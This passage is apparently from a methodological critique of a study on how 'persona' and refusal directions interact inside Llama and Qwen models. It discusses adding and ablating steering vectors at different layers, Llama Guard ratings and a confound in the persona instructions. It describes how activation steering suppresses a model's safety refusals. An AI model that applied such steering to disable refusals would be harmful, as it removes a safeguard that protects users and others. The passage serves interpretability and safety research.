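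Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal in earlier layers and that, in later layers, persona controls whether the model expresses it. The random direction is a useful control because removing it doesn't restore refusals.

The pattern across layers, however, largely reflects where they added the vector. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 can't undo an addition made at layer 20. Removing it at layer 20 cancels the addition immediately, but removing it later misses the part of the effect that has already spread to other directions. The sweep therefore shows how many layers later the addition can still be undone, not which layers normally matter for persona.

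The failure at layer 14 is also hard to interpret. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 98% of those responses unsafe, yet their average score for leaked harmful information was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. These contradictory ratings suggest that the two additions together disrupted the model's output, so the lack of refusals doesn't show that later layers blocked an intact refusal signal.

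The persona direction has a confound too. Several of the instructions for the negative group explicitly told the model to refuse or withhold information, so the direction may partly contrast answering with refusing rather than one character with another. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layer 20 was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two are far from exact opposites. But Zhao and colleagues' results show that two directions can both control refusal even when they are nearly at right angles.

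One row of the table bears directly on whether the models normally rely on this direction. Adding a vector and then removing everything along the same direction at the same layer gives exactly the hidden state that ablation alone would give:

h + αv − [v · (h + αv)]v = h − (v · h)v

The condition with both changes at layer 20 is therefore an ordinary ablation of the persona direction in an unsteered model. Llama's refusal rate was 96.8%, compared with 97.4% without any intervention, and Qwen's was 67.1%, compared with 69.0%. Later layers could have restored what the ablation removed. Llama also had little room for refusals to increase, but Qwen had plenty, so removing its normal level of compliance along this direction at layer 20 should have raised refusals if that level had been holding them down.
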